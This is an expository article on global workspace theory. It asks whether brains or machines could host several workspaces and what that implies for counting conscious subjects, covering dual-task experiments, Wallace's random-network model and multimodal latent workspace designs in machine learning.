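# Systems with several global workspaces, and how many conscious subjects they imply

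## What a workspace is and how there can be more than one

Global workspace theory is meant to explain why some of the information in a mind is conscious while most of it is not. According to the theory, a mind contains many specialised processes, or modules, for tasks such as recognising faces or moving a hand. The modules run side by side, mostly unconsciously, and share a small store called the global workspace. Information becomes conscious when it enters this store and the store sends it out to the modules at large, so that a person can remember it, talk about it and act on it. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), and it is now one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness.

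Most versions of the theory give each mind one workspace. But a workspace is a mechanism, and a system could in principle have more than one. Some models in neuroscience and machine learning do have several. If the contents of a workspace are conscious, such a system, unlike an ordinary human mind, raises the question of whether it contains one conscious subject, several, or no definite number.

### From blackboard programs to a theory of consciousness

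Baars set out to explain how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness comes out of a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has an enormous capacity (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021, *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*). He found a model in artificial intelligence. In the 1970s, when no single method could recognise spoken words reliably, Allen Newell and his colleagues built a program that combined many incomplete sources of knowledge. The sources shared a memory called a "blackboard", where each could post information and build on what the others had posted. For example, a rule of syntax might resolve an ambiguous sound. According to *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013), the program recognised nearly 1,000 words and could handle echoing rooms and mumbling speakers.

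Baars adopted the design and linked it to consciousness. He compared the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station, in passages reproduced on a University at Buffalo course page, *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009). The specialists compete or cooperate for access to the workspace, and whatever gains access goes out to every specialist that can use it. No central executive assigns the work. Different specialists may take the lead for different jobs, and the workspace is only where they exchange information.

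In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) define the workspace design by contrast with one that connects modules to one another in pairs. The difference in the number of links grows with the number of modules. Ten modules need 45 two-way links if every pair has its own, but only ten if each module has one link to a shared store.

The modules together produce far more information than the workspace can hold, so their outputs compete for entry. The competition is partly bottom-up, since a loud noise produces a strong signal and several modules can strengthen the same signal together. It is also partly top-down, because what the workspace already contains affects what gets in next. Baars also thought that a content needs positive feedback from the modules that receive it to stay in the workspace. Binocular rivalry is a simple demonstration of the workspace's limit.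 When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, the viewer sees the two pictures alternate rather than blend.

Versions of the theory differ on how much the workspace can hold. In the 2013 paper, Baars and colleagues estimated one to four unrelated items, with each broadcast lasting about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and acknowledged that nobody had satisfactorily explained why the limit is so tight. They compared the broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to reach everyone because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond, and which each listener interprets according to local conditions.

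### Ignition, and the case of a car horn

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues turned this psychological scheme into a model of neurons. Their main addition is ignition, the sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity by which a content enters the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated a chain of four brain areas and gave it stimuli of different lengths. Every stimulus, however brief, produced a short pulse of activity in the first two areas. When a stimulus lasted longer than a certain threshold, the activity also reached the two higher areas, which sent signals back down, creating a loop that sustained itself. Ignition activates only one scattered group of neurons that all code for the same object, and inhibits the neurons that code for competing objects.

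Suppose that a woman is expecting a taxi but is absorbed in a book when a car horn sounds in the street. Her auditory neurons respond, and her auditory modules work out the sound's pitch, loudness and direction. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) sets out three conditions for conscious access to visual information, which carry over naturally to sound. First, sensory neurons must explicitly represent the information, as they do here. Second, the representation must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second stage of processing, in a network that includes parietal and prefrontal cortex. Third, the representation must then ignite.

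The first time the horn sounds, it does not ignite, because the sentence she is reading occupies the workspace and attention is amplifying that sentence rather than the sounds from the street. Dehaene's 2025–2026 lecture course, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, calls such a stimulus preconscious. It is strong enough to become conscious, but its activity stays within the sensory and motor processors because attention is elsewhere. A subliminal stimulus is too weak or too brief to enter the workspace. The preconscious horn may still have effects, for instance by making her quicker to recognise a related sound, but if asked what she was aware of, she would mention only the book.

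Then the driver leans on the horn. The signal is now longer and stronger. It also matters to her, which helps it compete, since Baars held that important signals can break through even when a person is absorbed in something else. The activity crosses the threshold, spreads to the workspace neurons and returns to the auditory areas, where it amplifies the sound that started it. The sentence drops out of the workspace, which now broadcasts the horn to the other modules. Memory retrieves the time of the booking, the motor system turns her head, and the language system can produce the words "that's my taxi". A moment later other content, perhaps the whereabouts of her coat, replaces the horn.

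### What counts as one workspace

Modules also have memories of their own. A module that detects motion has to keep one image long enough to compare it with the next. Baars allowed for this by giving each processor "local variables" in addition to the global symbols they all share. The stored image is not in a workspace, because only the motion module writes and reads it. A robot whose ten modules have only private memories therefore has no workspace.

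*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) offers a more exact test of whether a store is a workspace. The rest of the network must be able to drive the store, and the store's activity must in turn affect the rest of the network. A densely wired hub could fail this test by sending the same uninformative signal to every region it connects to.

How far a broadcast must reach is less settled, and the answer affects whether a system can have two workspaces. An influential list of conditions by Butlin and colleagues (2023) requires that the contents be available to all modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is too strict. They imagine giving a conscious system one more module, which can send information to the workspace but receives nothing back, and find it hard to believe that this would end the system's consciousness. They require only a broadcast to "sufficiently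 many" modules, and give no number. If a workspace must reach every module in the system, a machine with two stores that each serve half of its modules has no workspace. It has two only if we measure each store's reach against the group of modules that feed it, as anyone who speaks of several workspaces in one system must do.

A workspace also need not be a place. In Baars and colleagues' 2013 account, a broadcast may start in visual cortex at one moment and in prefrontal cortex at the next. They still count a single workspace because, they argue, global broadcasts interfere with each other, so only one can occur at a time. By the same reasoning, a brain or machine with two workspaces would have to be able to run two broadcasts at once without either displacing the other.

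There is no agreed procedure for identifying a global workspace. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that there is no principled formal way to determine whether an arbitrary system has one, or even what exactly broadcasting is. Some cases are still clear, and three arrangements need to be distinguished.

*Parallel workspaces* are two or more workspaces in one system, none of which contains another. A delivery robot would have them if its balance, leg and floor-sensing modules shared one workspace while its hearing, speech and route-planning modules shared another.

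*Nested workspaces* are arranged in levels, with the contents or activity of a lower workspace feeding into a higher one. A two-armed robot would have nested workspaces if the touch, grip and joint modules in each arm competed for access to that arm's workspace, and the winners from the two arms then competed for access to a workspace that served the whole body.

A system with *modality-specific spaces joined by one workspace* has only one global workspace, though it may look like it has several. A trained neural network represents its inputs as vectors (lists of numbers), and the set of vectors it uses is its latent space. Networks trained separately on images and on sounds have different latent spaces, and neither can use the other's vectors directly. VanRullen and Kanai (2021) proposed joining such networks through a global latent workspace, a learned space that each network's vectors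 can be translated into and out of. A robot built this way could translate its camera's representation of a barking dog into the shared format, and then into a representation that its hearing network could use. The robot has one workspace however many senses it has, because each sense's own latent space is available only to that sense's network.

Real systems may fall between these types. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that nothing about the architecture forces a designer to make information available either to every module or to none.

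### Subjects, and three questions about them

"Subject" has many meanings in philosophy, and the number of subjects depends on which one is used. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, begin with the example of Marcel, who sips tea with cake crumbs in it and thinks of his childhood. He feels the warmth, tastes the cake and remembers the town, and there is something it is like to have all three experiences together. This relation between experiences is called phenomenal unity. Some philosophers hold that experiences are unified because they are parts of one larger experience, and others that a basic relation of "co-consciousness" links them to one another. The definition of a subject does not depend on which view is right.

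A subject here is a maximal bundle of unified experiences. If experiences A, B and C are all unified with one another and with nothing else, they make up one subject. The bundle has to be maximal to prevent double counting, so Marcel's warmth and taste, without the memory, do not form a second, smaller subject inside him. If his body also hosted an experience unified with none of these three, it would contain a second subject. Subjects are therefore not the same as bodies or persons, and two of them might in principle run one body and cooperate so well that everyone took them for a single person. The definition does not give a clear count in cases of partial unity, where A is unified with B and B with C, but A is not unified with C. It is also an assumption that each animal houses exactly one conscious individual, and Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) note in *Counting subjects* that some researchers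 question it for some groups of animals.

These definitions separate three questions: how many workspaces a system has, whether their contents are conscious, and how many subjects there are. The delivery robot has two workspaces by construction. If the contents of neither are conscious, it contains no subject. If only one workspace has conscious contents, and these are unified, there is one subject. If both do, there may be two subjects, or one whose experiences come from both workspaces. Deciding which requires not only the wiring diagram but also a claim about what makes experiences unified. The need for that claim is easy to overlook when there is only one workspace. Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, remarks that the theory might explain unity "if there's only one workspace", since everything in it would then be present together.

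Having a workspace does not automatically make a system conscious, either. Information is access conscious when it is available for reasoning, speech and action, while a state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. A workspace provides access consciousness more or less by definition, but the claim that it also provides phenomenal consciousness needs its own argument. Very small systems make that claim harder to accept. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* describes a network of two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace that meets the theory's functional criteria, yet few people would call it conscious. There is room for doubt about larger systems too. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a set of representations inside a language model that behaves like a global workspace, with limited capacity, broadcast and ignition-like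 transitions. But it does so within a single forward pass, the one-way run of computation from input to output, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cautions that this does not by itself establish recurrence, the feeding back of activity that several theories of consciousness require.

The theory is in dispute for human beings too. People may have experiences that never reach the workspace, such as a constant faint feeling of their feet in their shoes. Dehaene notes that Victor Lamme, Ned Block and others regard the preconscious state as a form of experience that the person cannot report. If they are right, the woman at her desk heard the horn the first time. Schwitzgebel also raises the possibility that something could be widely broadcast without being conscious. For example, a speaker's wish to impress the audience might shape everything she does during a talk without being conscious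 from moment to moment. Even if workspace and consciousness coincided perfectly in human beings, they might not coincide in an octopus or a machine.

Using workspaces to work out how many subjects a system contains assumes that something like global workspace theory is true. On Block and Lamme's view, experiences can occur outside a workspace, so counting workspaces would leave out some of the experiences that have to be assigned to subjects.

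## Why the brain is usually given a single workspace, and how a machine could have several

The main reason to think the brain has one workspace is that ignition inhibits rival contents, so a second content has to wait until the first fades. If a person had two independent workspaces, a content that lost the competition in one could still win in the other, and the person should be able to deal with two unrelated things at once. People with intact brains are bad at this, even when both things are very simple.

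### Two tasks at once

When an experimenter briefly shows two targets in quick succession, viewers often report the first but miss the second, which appears while the first is still igniting. In his lectures, Dehaene treats this effect, the attentional blink, as a sign that both targets compete for one limited system. The workspace model predicts that the blink is all-or-none, so that viewers either see the second target or miss it completely. It also predicts that the blink lasts longer when the first target takes more processing, and that a first target viewers do not consciously see causes no blink.

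If both stimuli are easy to notice, the second response is delayed rather than missed, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, measured it with two tasks that used different senses and different hands. Participants pressed a key with the right hand to indicate whether a number they saw was larger or smaller than 45, and a key with the left hand to indicate whether a tone they heard was high or low. Sixteen people did the number task first and another sixteen did the tone task first. The gap between the stimuli varied randomly from 0 to 1,025 milliseconds.

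Sigman and Dehaene's model divides each task into perception, a central stage that accumulates evidence until it reaches a decision, and a motor stage that carries out the response. The perceptual and motor stages of one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but only one central stage can run at a time. If both stimuli arrive together, the brain perceives the second one straight away but has to finish the first decision before it can start the second. If the second stimulus arrives 100 milliseconds later, the wait is 100 milliseconds shorter, so the second response still comes at the same moment after the start of the trial. Once the gap is long enough for the first decision to be over, delaying the second stimulus further delays the second response by the same amount. The measured response times followed this pattern, with the tasks interfering at gaps of up to 350 milliseconds and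 running independently at gaps of 600 or more.

Sigman and Dehaene also made the number task harder in ways that should lengthen different stages. Numbers close to 45 make the decision harder. When the number task came first, these numbers slowed its response by 91 milliseconds. They also slowed the tone response that followed by 100 milliseconds at short gaps, but did not change it at long gaps. Asking for two taps instead of one slowed the number response by 175 milliseconds but had no significant effect on the tone response, because the next decision can start while the fingers are still moving. Spelling the number out as a word lengthened perception. When the number task came second, this made no difference at short gaps, because the extra reading happened during a wait that would have occurred anyway. For the simplest version of the task, the central stage took about 550 milliseconds,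 and perception and movement together took 180.

Responses to the first task were about 150 milliseconds slower than the model predicted, whatever the gap. Sigman and Dehaene suggested that people need time to prepare to do two tasks in a set order. In a follow-up with an unpredictable order, *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (2006), they found evidence of such active preparation in addition to the bottleneck.

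If one workspace had connected hearing to the left hand and another had connected sight to the right hand, neither task should have had to wait for the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence against two workspaces that can each take a task from stimulus to response. It is weaker evidence about experience. Dehaene thinks conscious access is also queued and can come long after the stimulus, but someone who locates experience in earlier sensory activity, as Lamme does, could accept all the results and still hold that the participants heard the tone on time and were late only in deciding about it.

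Psychologists also disagree about whether the limit is fixed. According to *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025), one of the most prominent models puts a structural bottleneck at the selection of a response, while other accounts hold that people work serially as a strategy. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* (2020) describes experiments in which Lehle, Hübner and Steinhauser told participants to handle two tasks either in parallel or one after the other. Working in parallel caused more interference, but heart rate and skin conductance indicated that it took less effort, and people tended to work this way when given no instructions. These results are hard to explain with a strict bottleneck and easier to explain with a limited capacity that people can divide between tasks. That would still be a single capacity, so the results are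 not evidence for a second workspace.

Sigman and Dehaene acknowledge rare cases in which people perform two tasks in parallel with no loss of performance, usually after a lot of practice. They suggest that a highly trained task may trigger its response directly, without a central decision. If so, practice lets a task bypass the workspace, and these cases again don't require a second one.

*The Brain's Router* (2010) proposes that the brain has a serial stage, or router, to link its parallel processors into chains it has never used before. This lets people follow almost any new instruction, such as pressing a key with the right hand when a red square appears. Each step takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, according to the paper, and the linking ties up much of the brain's resources during that time. An engineer who wanted to avoid this bottleneck could build a machine with two such routers.

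### Many possible sites, one broadcast

Baars and colleagues argue that conscious contents are too varied for any one anatomical hub to produce them all. They propose a *functional* hub, a temporary coalition of neurons that settles on one interpretation of the input and broadcasts it. Such a coalition can form, and start a broadcast, in many parts of the cortex and thalamus. The sight of a single star on a dark night might be broadcast from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The sight of a coffee cup within reach might be broadcast from the inferotemporal cortex, where representations of whole objects emerge, and the feeling of having a word on the tip of the tongue from prefrontal cortex. Baars and colleagues compare the coalitions to radio channels competing for a narrow frequency band.

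On this account, the number of sites that can broadcast does not affect the number of workspaces, just as a building with forty microphones and one set of loudspeakers has a single public address system. A second workspace would require a second broadcast at the same time, which Baars and colleagues rule out. They allow that brain events may stay local for 100 milliseconds or less before full conscious contents emerge. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki goes further and attributes "micro-conscious" activity to the colour areas of the cortex when a person sees something red. If Zeki is right, a brain could have several local experiences at once but only one workspace.

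Brain scans suggest how the work of a single workspace might be divided. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of shared information. Most of what a person sees with two eyes is redundant, because either eye can supply it. The depth seen by comparing the two images is synergistic, because it requires both eyes together. Luppi and colleagues reasoned that a workspace should be rich in synergy, because it combines information. Within it they looked for *gateways*, regions that collect information from many different modules through synergistic links, and *broadcasters*, regions that have redundant links to many modules, since broadcasting information means sending out copies of it.

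They examined scans of 100 people at rest, divided each brain into 454 regions, and calculated how the past activity of each pair of regions predicted the pair's future activity. The gateways were mainly in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in memory and in thinking about oneself. The broadcasters were mainly in the executive control network, especially in lateral prefrontal cortex, which supporters of the neuronal workspace theory had already identified as a major broadcaster.

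Luppi and colleagues then studied 15 volunteers who had received the anaesthetic propofol and 22 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after brain injury. They measured integrated information, roughly the information that two regions carry together beyond what each carries alone. All the links that weakened in both groups and recovered when the anaesthetic wore off ran between gateways. Integrated information rose in lateral prefrontal cortex, although the increases varied with the method of analysis. The weakening common to both groups appeared with the revised formula for integrated information but not with an older one.

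The division into gateways and broadcasters shows how a single workspace can have many parts. Luppi and colleagues give an engineering reason for the arrangement: a workspace with only one entrance or exit could fail completely if that unit broke. But they did not set out to count workspaces. They identified workspace regions by total synergy, treated those regions as one group, and used a scanning method that cannot follow events lasting a tenth of a second. If two workspaces had been running side by side, the analysis would probably have put both in the same group.

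A larger test of the neuronal theory, published in *Nature* in 2025, had mixed results. It was run by the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed on their predictions in advance. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time while the researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography and electrodes inside the skull. In the workspace theory's favour, inferior frontal cortex carried information about what the participants saw, and frontal and early visual areas synchronised in a way that depended on the content. Against it, prefrontal cortex carried little information about some aspects of the images, and the burst of activity, or ignition, that the theory's supporters had predicted when an image disappeared generally did not occur.

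The missing burst matters for the number of workspaces because ignition is supposed to keep rival contents out. If people can become conscious of an image's disappearance without ignition, contents may not always have to compete in the way the theory describes. A supporter can reply that participants may not have been conscious of the disappearance at that moment, and Dehaene holds that conscious access need not last as long as the stimulus. The researchers also did not find the sustained synchronisation in posterior cortex that the rival theory predicted. Neither result directly supports a second workspace, and the behavioural delays remain the best evidence that human beings have only one.

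### Wallace's network of modules

A machine does not have to be wired like a human brain. In *Machine Hyperconsciousness* (2006), Rodrick Wallace tried to work out mathematically what a machine with several workspaces would be like, using human institutions as his model. A large company can do many things at once because its departments, committees and informal groups each exchange information among themselves, but it does them slowly. Wallace's "hyperconscious" machine would have as many workspaces as a large institution and run them at the speed of an individual mind, with each cycle taking a few hundred milliseconds.

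Wallace starts with the modules. A module is anything that compares an incoming signal with a learned picture of the world and chooses a response from a larger repertoire. As it works, it goes through a sequence of internal states, and only some sequences end with it recognising a pattern and acting. Wallace treats these "meaningful" sequences as the sentences of a language. If N(n) is the number of meaningful sequences of length n, the richness of the language is

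H = lim (n→∞) log N(n) / n.

If the number of a module's meaningful sequences doubles with each extra step, the module has a richness of one bit per step. The definition applies equally to a patch of cortex, a computer program or an accounts department.

Wallace then defines links between modules using mutual information, which measures how much the state of one module reveals about the state of another. Mutual information can take any value from zero upwards, so he introduces a threshold, ω (omega), and counts two modules as linked only if their mutual information exceeds it. Choosing a value of ω therefore reduces exchanges of varying strength to a simple network of modules and links.

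Wallace doesn't know which modules will exchange information, so he assumes at first that the links between them are random. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied such networks in 1960. When there are few links, the modules form small, separate clusters. When the number of links among M modules passes about M/2, so that each module has one link on average, a much larger cluster suddenly forms. This *giant component* contains a fixed share of all the modules, however large M is, and the network has only one.

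Its size follows from a short argument. Let α be the share of modules in the giant component and c the average number of links per module. A module is outside the component only if every one of its links leads to another module outside, and in a large random network the chance of that is e^(−cα). So

1 − α = e^(−cα).

The corresponding equation in Wallace's paper has a misplaced bracket, but his numerical example is correct. With M ln 2 links, c is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and α = 1/2 solves the equation. For a machine with 1,000 modules, the sizes are roughly these:

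| Random links | Average links per module | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | usually a few dozen modules |
| 500 | 1.0 | on the order of 100 modules |
| 693 (M ln 2) | 1.39 | about 500 modules |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | about 800 modules |

Between 400 and 693 links, scattered clusters turn into a network in which half of the modules can reach one another.

Wallace identifies the giant component with the global workspace. The modules work separately below the transition, but above it a large group of them begins to act collectively and acquires a language of its own, which becomes richer as the component grows. The abrupt transition is also Wallace's counterpart to ignition, since in both cases a small increase past a threshold has a large effect.

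Wallace also uses the threshold to explain inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something conspicuous while attending to something else. Once a giant component has formed, its structure fixes a critical value of ω. Modules whose exchanges with the component are weaker than that value are excluded, so their contents do not become conscious. On this account, the woman who was too absorbed in her book to hear the first car horn had an auditory module that was working normally but was not in the component.

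This notion of a workspace is looser than Baars's original one. A module belongs to a component if it is connected to the others only by some chain of links, perhaps a long one. The definition does not require a small shared store, competition for entry, or a single content that every member receives. A network could have a giant component in which information spreads only from one module to the next, changing slightly at each step. Modules probably have to meet the condition in Wallace's model to share a workspace, but meeting it does not guarantee that they share one.

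### Several giant components

Even if a random network can have only one giant component, Wallace allows for several workspaces by postulating several kinds of exchange among the same modules, each with its own threshold and its own giant component. For example, a company's staff might exchange information about budgets through one set of contacts and about product design through another, and some employees would belong to both groups. With m workspaces, the machine's state at time k includes a list of thresholds, Ωₖ = (ω₁, …, ωₘ). Attention is then the path this list takes over time as signals from outside and inside the machine adjust the thresholds.

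As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a machine's 1,000 modules have 693 random links of one kind and, independently, 693 of another. Each kind of link joins about 500 modules into a giant component. About 250 modules belong to both components and another 250 to neither. These parallel workspaces therefore share about a quarter of the machine's modules, whereas the delivery robot's two workspaces share none.

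Wallace assumes in his model that there are several workspaces. He does not show that two kinds of exchange would stay separate once the same modules took part in both, and a shared module might easily carry content from one workspace into the other. He also calls the whole machine hyperconscious without arguing that it has experiences, or that they would belong to one subject.

Wallace suggests that a machine with several workspaces would have less inattentional blindness. A single workspace tuned to one task shuts out unrelated signals, but a machine with several could keep some of them tuned to other things. The delivery robot could devote one workspace to a difficult staircase and still hear someone shout a warning. Wallace presents this as something that "one suspects" intuitively, and he did not test it on a working system.

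He also doesn't think that extra workspaces would eliminate the problem. He compares a machine's attention to the retina, which can register a huge range of colours with only three kinds of receptor because their sensitivities suit the light that reaches them. A small set of well-tuned thresholds could cover a wide range of signals in the same way, but a badly tuned set would miss important ones however many workspaces there were. The machine's history may also limit which settings it can reach. It could even get trapped in a pattern of behaviour until something outside pushed it out.

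Several workspaces also have to communicate with one another, and Wallace expects this to be a serious source of failure. He bases his argument on the rate distortion theorem from information theory. For any average level of error the receiver will accept, a channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information. If the sender exceeds that rate, the average error must rise above the accepted level, whatever encoding the sender uses.

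A simple case, again with invented numbers, shows the size of the effect. One workspace produces 1,000 yes-or-no facts per second, with both answers equally likely, and the channel to the other workspace carries 500 bits per second. For facts of this kind, an error rate of D requires at least

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

bits per fact. The channel provides half a bit per fact, and R(D) = 0.5 when D is about 0.11. At best, then, about 11 per cent of the facts arrive wrong. To bring the errors down to 1 per cent, the first workspace would have to slow to about 540 facts per second, or the channel would have to carry about 920 bits per second.

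Wallace gives the example of a shift change in a hospital emergency department, when the outgoing staff quickly brief the incoming staff. Studies of medical error have found that mistakes often arise at this point. Each shift may understand its patients well, but the handover is too fast for the amount of information it has to convey. In a machine with many workspaces, a message might pass through several such handovers and pick up errors at each one.

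The theorem applies to every channel, including the one between a camera module and a single workspace, so Wallace seems to overstate the case in describing this failure as apparently unique to systems with multiple workspaces. A poor channel gives even a machine with one workspace a poor picture of the world. A second workspace adds the danger that the machine will hold two contradictory pictures, with no shared store in which to reconcile them.

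A designer could reduce the errors by giving the workspaces a faster channel. But by Wallace's definition, modules that share more information have stronger links. Past some point, the links between the two workspaces would exceed the threshold, and the two components would merge into a single workspace.

Institutions face similar problems, and Wallace thinks law, custom and tradition, developed through centuries of trial and error, keep them stable. Machines have nothing equivalent, and he concludes that reliable hyperconscious machines may not be possible without an engineering substitute. He nevertheless saw a practical use for the design in computer chips with many cores, which were proving very hard to program. *Biologically inspired distributed machine cognition* (Wallace 2007) applies the same mathematics to these chips. Emergency teams and other small, disciplined groups organise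 themselves without a detailed program, and he hoped cores could do the same. He guessed that the time needed to coordinate N workspaces grows with log N, in which case going from 10 workspaces to 1,000 would only triple it.

### How wiring and threshold affect the count

The rule that there is only one giant component depends on random wiring. Suppose that a random network of 1,000 modules and 693 links contained two separate clusters of 250 modules each. The clusters would form 62,500 pairs of modules, one from each cluster, and each pair would have about a 0.14 per cent chance of being linked. On average, about 87 links would run between the clusters, and one would be enough to join them. Two large clusters therefore almost never stay separate if a module is as likely to link to a distant module as to a nearby one.

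Wallace acknowledges that the brain's wiring is not random and defends the assumption as a useful simplification. The real anatomy may make a single component even more likely. In his lectures, Dehaene cites a review of decades of research on the macaque brain, which found connections between 66 per cent of pairs of cortical areas, and between 92 per cent of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas. Connected areas are not necessarily exchanging much information at a given moment, but it is hard to see how such a dense core could split into two groups that did not interact at all.

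Engineers, by contrast, usually build machines from parts that have many connections inside them and few between them. In such a machine, the number of giant components depends on the threshold. For example (this illustration is not Wallace's), suppose a machine has two clusters of 500 modules each. Each cluster contains 500 strong links placed at random, so each module has two on average. Fifty weak links connect the two clusters.

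If ω is higher than the strength of the weak links, those links do not count. Each cluster then has a giant component of about 400 modules, and by Wallace's definition the machine has two workspaces. If ω is lower, the same machine has one workspace, because the weak links count as much as the strong ones. About 32 of them run from one giant component to the other, joining the two into a single component of about 820 modules. Even five weak links would give a better than 99 per cent chance of joining them.

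Wallace treats ω as a detection limit that the system itself adjusts, not as an observer's arbitrary choice, and he says it depends on the structure of the giant component at the time. This does not settle how many workspaces the two-cluster machine has, because two components would support a high threshold that keeps them separate, while a single component would support a low threshold that keeps it whole. If the machine can adjust ω from moment to moment, the number of workspaces could also go from two to one and back within a second.

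A more promising approach is to look at what the weak links do. As with the brain, one test is whether two broadcasts can run at once. An engineer could put a different content into each cluster and see whether both persist. The engineer could also easily adapt Sigman and Dehaene's experiment by giving each cluster a task and varying the gap between the tasks. If the second task had to wait at short gaps but not at long ones, the clusters would be sharing a bottleneck, and the low threshold would be the right one for counting workspaces. If neither task ever delayed the other, the high threshold would be right. The results might also be mixed, with some pairs of tasks having to queue and others not, because weak links could let an urgent content in one cluster interrupt the other cluster while routine contents stayed where they were.

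## One workspace joining separate spaces for each sense

Engineers often build machines from pretrained networks, such as one for images and one for text, each with its own latent space. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020; journal version 2021) proposed connecting such networks through one workspace that translates between them. Their machine has a single workspace by design, but each sense also keeps its own representational space, and it is less clear whether any of these is also a workspace.

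### Translation in and translation out

The proposal starts with two or more modules, each trained separately and with its own latent space. A module can handle a sense, but it can also be a language network, a long-term memory or a controller for a robot arm. VanRullen and Kanai recommend including networks that can also turn a latent vector back into an image or a movement. A network that only classifies its input could send information to the workspace, but the workspace could not use that network to imagine a scene or move a limb.

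The workspace is another latent space, not tied to any one sense. VanRullen and Kanai expect it to be about as large as each module's space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all of them together. It therefore can't hold everything at once, and attention has to select what enters. They borrow this selection mechanism from the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The workspace produces a *query*, a vector that depends on the current task. Each module produces a *key*, a vector that depends on what it is currently representing. A module is connected to the workspace if its key matches the query. An unusually strong or surprising input has a "master key" that gets it in whatever the query is. For the woman with the book, the first car horn would have produced a key that didn't match, and the long blast would have produced a master key.

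The workspace also contains an internal copy of each module's latent space. Connecting a module means clamping its latent vector to this copy, so that a change in either one changes the other. The content then passes through the shared space and is translated into the format of every other module. In VanRullen and Kanai's example, a machine sees a tiger, and the word "tiger" and a plan for running away both appear in the workspace, each in its own internal copy. But the machine runs only if its motor module is connected at that moment, and says "tiger" only if its speech module is.

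Broadcast in this design therefore has two stages. A translation is *available* to every module, but only the connected modules receive it. On a generous reading, this would satisfy Butlin and colleagues' requirement that contents be available to all modules. VanRullen and Kanai suggest that the unused translations correspond to what Francis Crick and Christof Koch called the penumbra of consciousness, the activity that a conscious state produces but does not include. They also suggest that ignition occurs because each translation feeds back into the shared space and may alter it, which keeps activity circulating between the formats.

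A common space can reduce the number of translators needed, as a shared store reduces the number of links. Direct translation between n modules requires n(n − 1) one-way translators. With a workspace, each module needs one encoder into the common space and one decoder out of it, which makes 2n in total. The workspace therefore needs more translators than the direct method for two modules (four rather than two), the same number for three (six), and fewer for five (ten rather than 20).

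### Four ways to be wrong

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built an early version with two modules, one for vision and one for language. It included only the translation system. They left out feedback over time, as well as attention, since only one module used the workspace at a time.

Let x be the vision module's latent vector for an image, and y the language module's latent vector for a description of the same image. The encoders E_v and E_t turn x and y into workspace vectors, and the decoders D_v and D_t turn workspace vectors back into the two modules' formats. Devillers and colleagues froze the modules and trained only these four small networks by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is. They used four losses, each averaged or summed over many examples.

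The translation loss compares a translated vector with the correct one:

L_tr = ½ [ ‖D_t(E_v(x)) − y‖² + ‖D_v(E_t(y)) − x‖² ].

The contrastive loss concerns the workspace itself. An image and its description should have nearly the same workspace vector, and an image and someone else's description should not. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between E_v(x_i) and E_t(y_j), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let m_ij be 1 if image i and description j belong together, and 0 otherwise. Then

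L_cont = −Σ_i Σ_j [ m_ij log s_ij + (1 − m_ij) log(1 − s_ij) ].

As written, this formula fails whenever a similarity is negative, because a negative number has no real logarithm. A later paper from the same group describes the loss as InfoNCE, a standard method that converts the similarities into probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Both losses require matched pairs, which are expensive to collect. The other two need only images without descriptions, or descriptions without images. The demi-cycle loss sends a vector into the workspace and straight back to its own module:

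L_dcy = ½ [ ‖D_v(E_v(x)) − x‖² + ‖D_t(E_t(y)) − y‖² ].

It penalises an encoder for throwing away information that its own sense needs. The full-cycle loss translates a vector into the other format and back again:

L_cy = ½ [ ‖D_v(E_t(D_t(E_v(x)))) − x‖² + ‖D_t(E_v(D_v(E_t(y)))) − y‖² ].

Training minimises a weighted sum of all four. Devillers and colleagues use a toy case to show that the cycles are not enough on their own. Suppose a system has to match the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If it matches a with 2, b with 3 and c with 1, every round trip returns to its starting point, so the cycle loss is zero even though every match is wrong. All six possible one-to-one pairings give zero cycle loss. Specifying that a goes with 1 and c with 3 leaves only the correct one. A few matched examples can therefore correct a translation that unmatched data has made consistent but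 not necessarily right.

The losses also support one another. If translation is perfect, D_t(E_v(x)) = y, and if the demi-cycle is perfect, D_t(E_t(y)) = y. If D_t also never gives the same output for two different inputs, E_v(x) and E_t(y) must be the same workspace vector. Minimizing the contrastive loss likewise brings these two vectors together.

### One image, to a sentence and back

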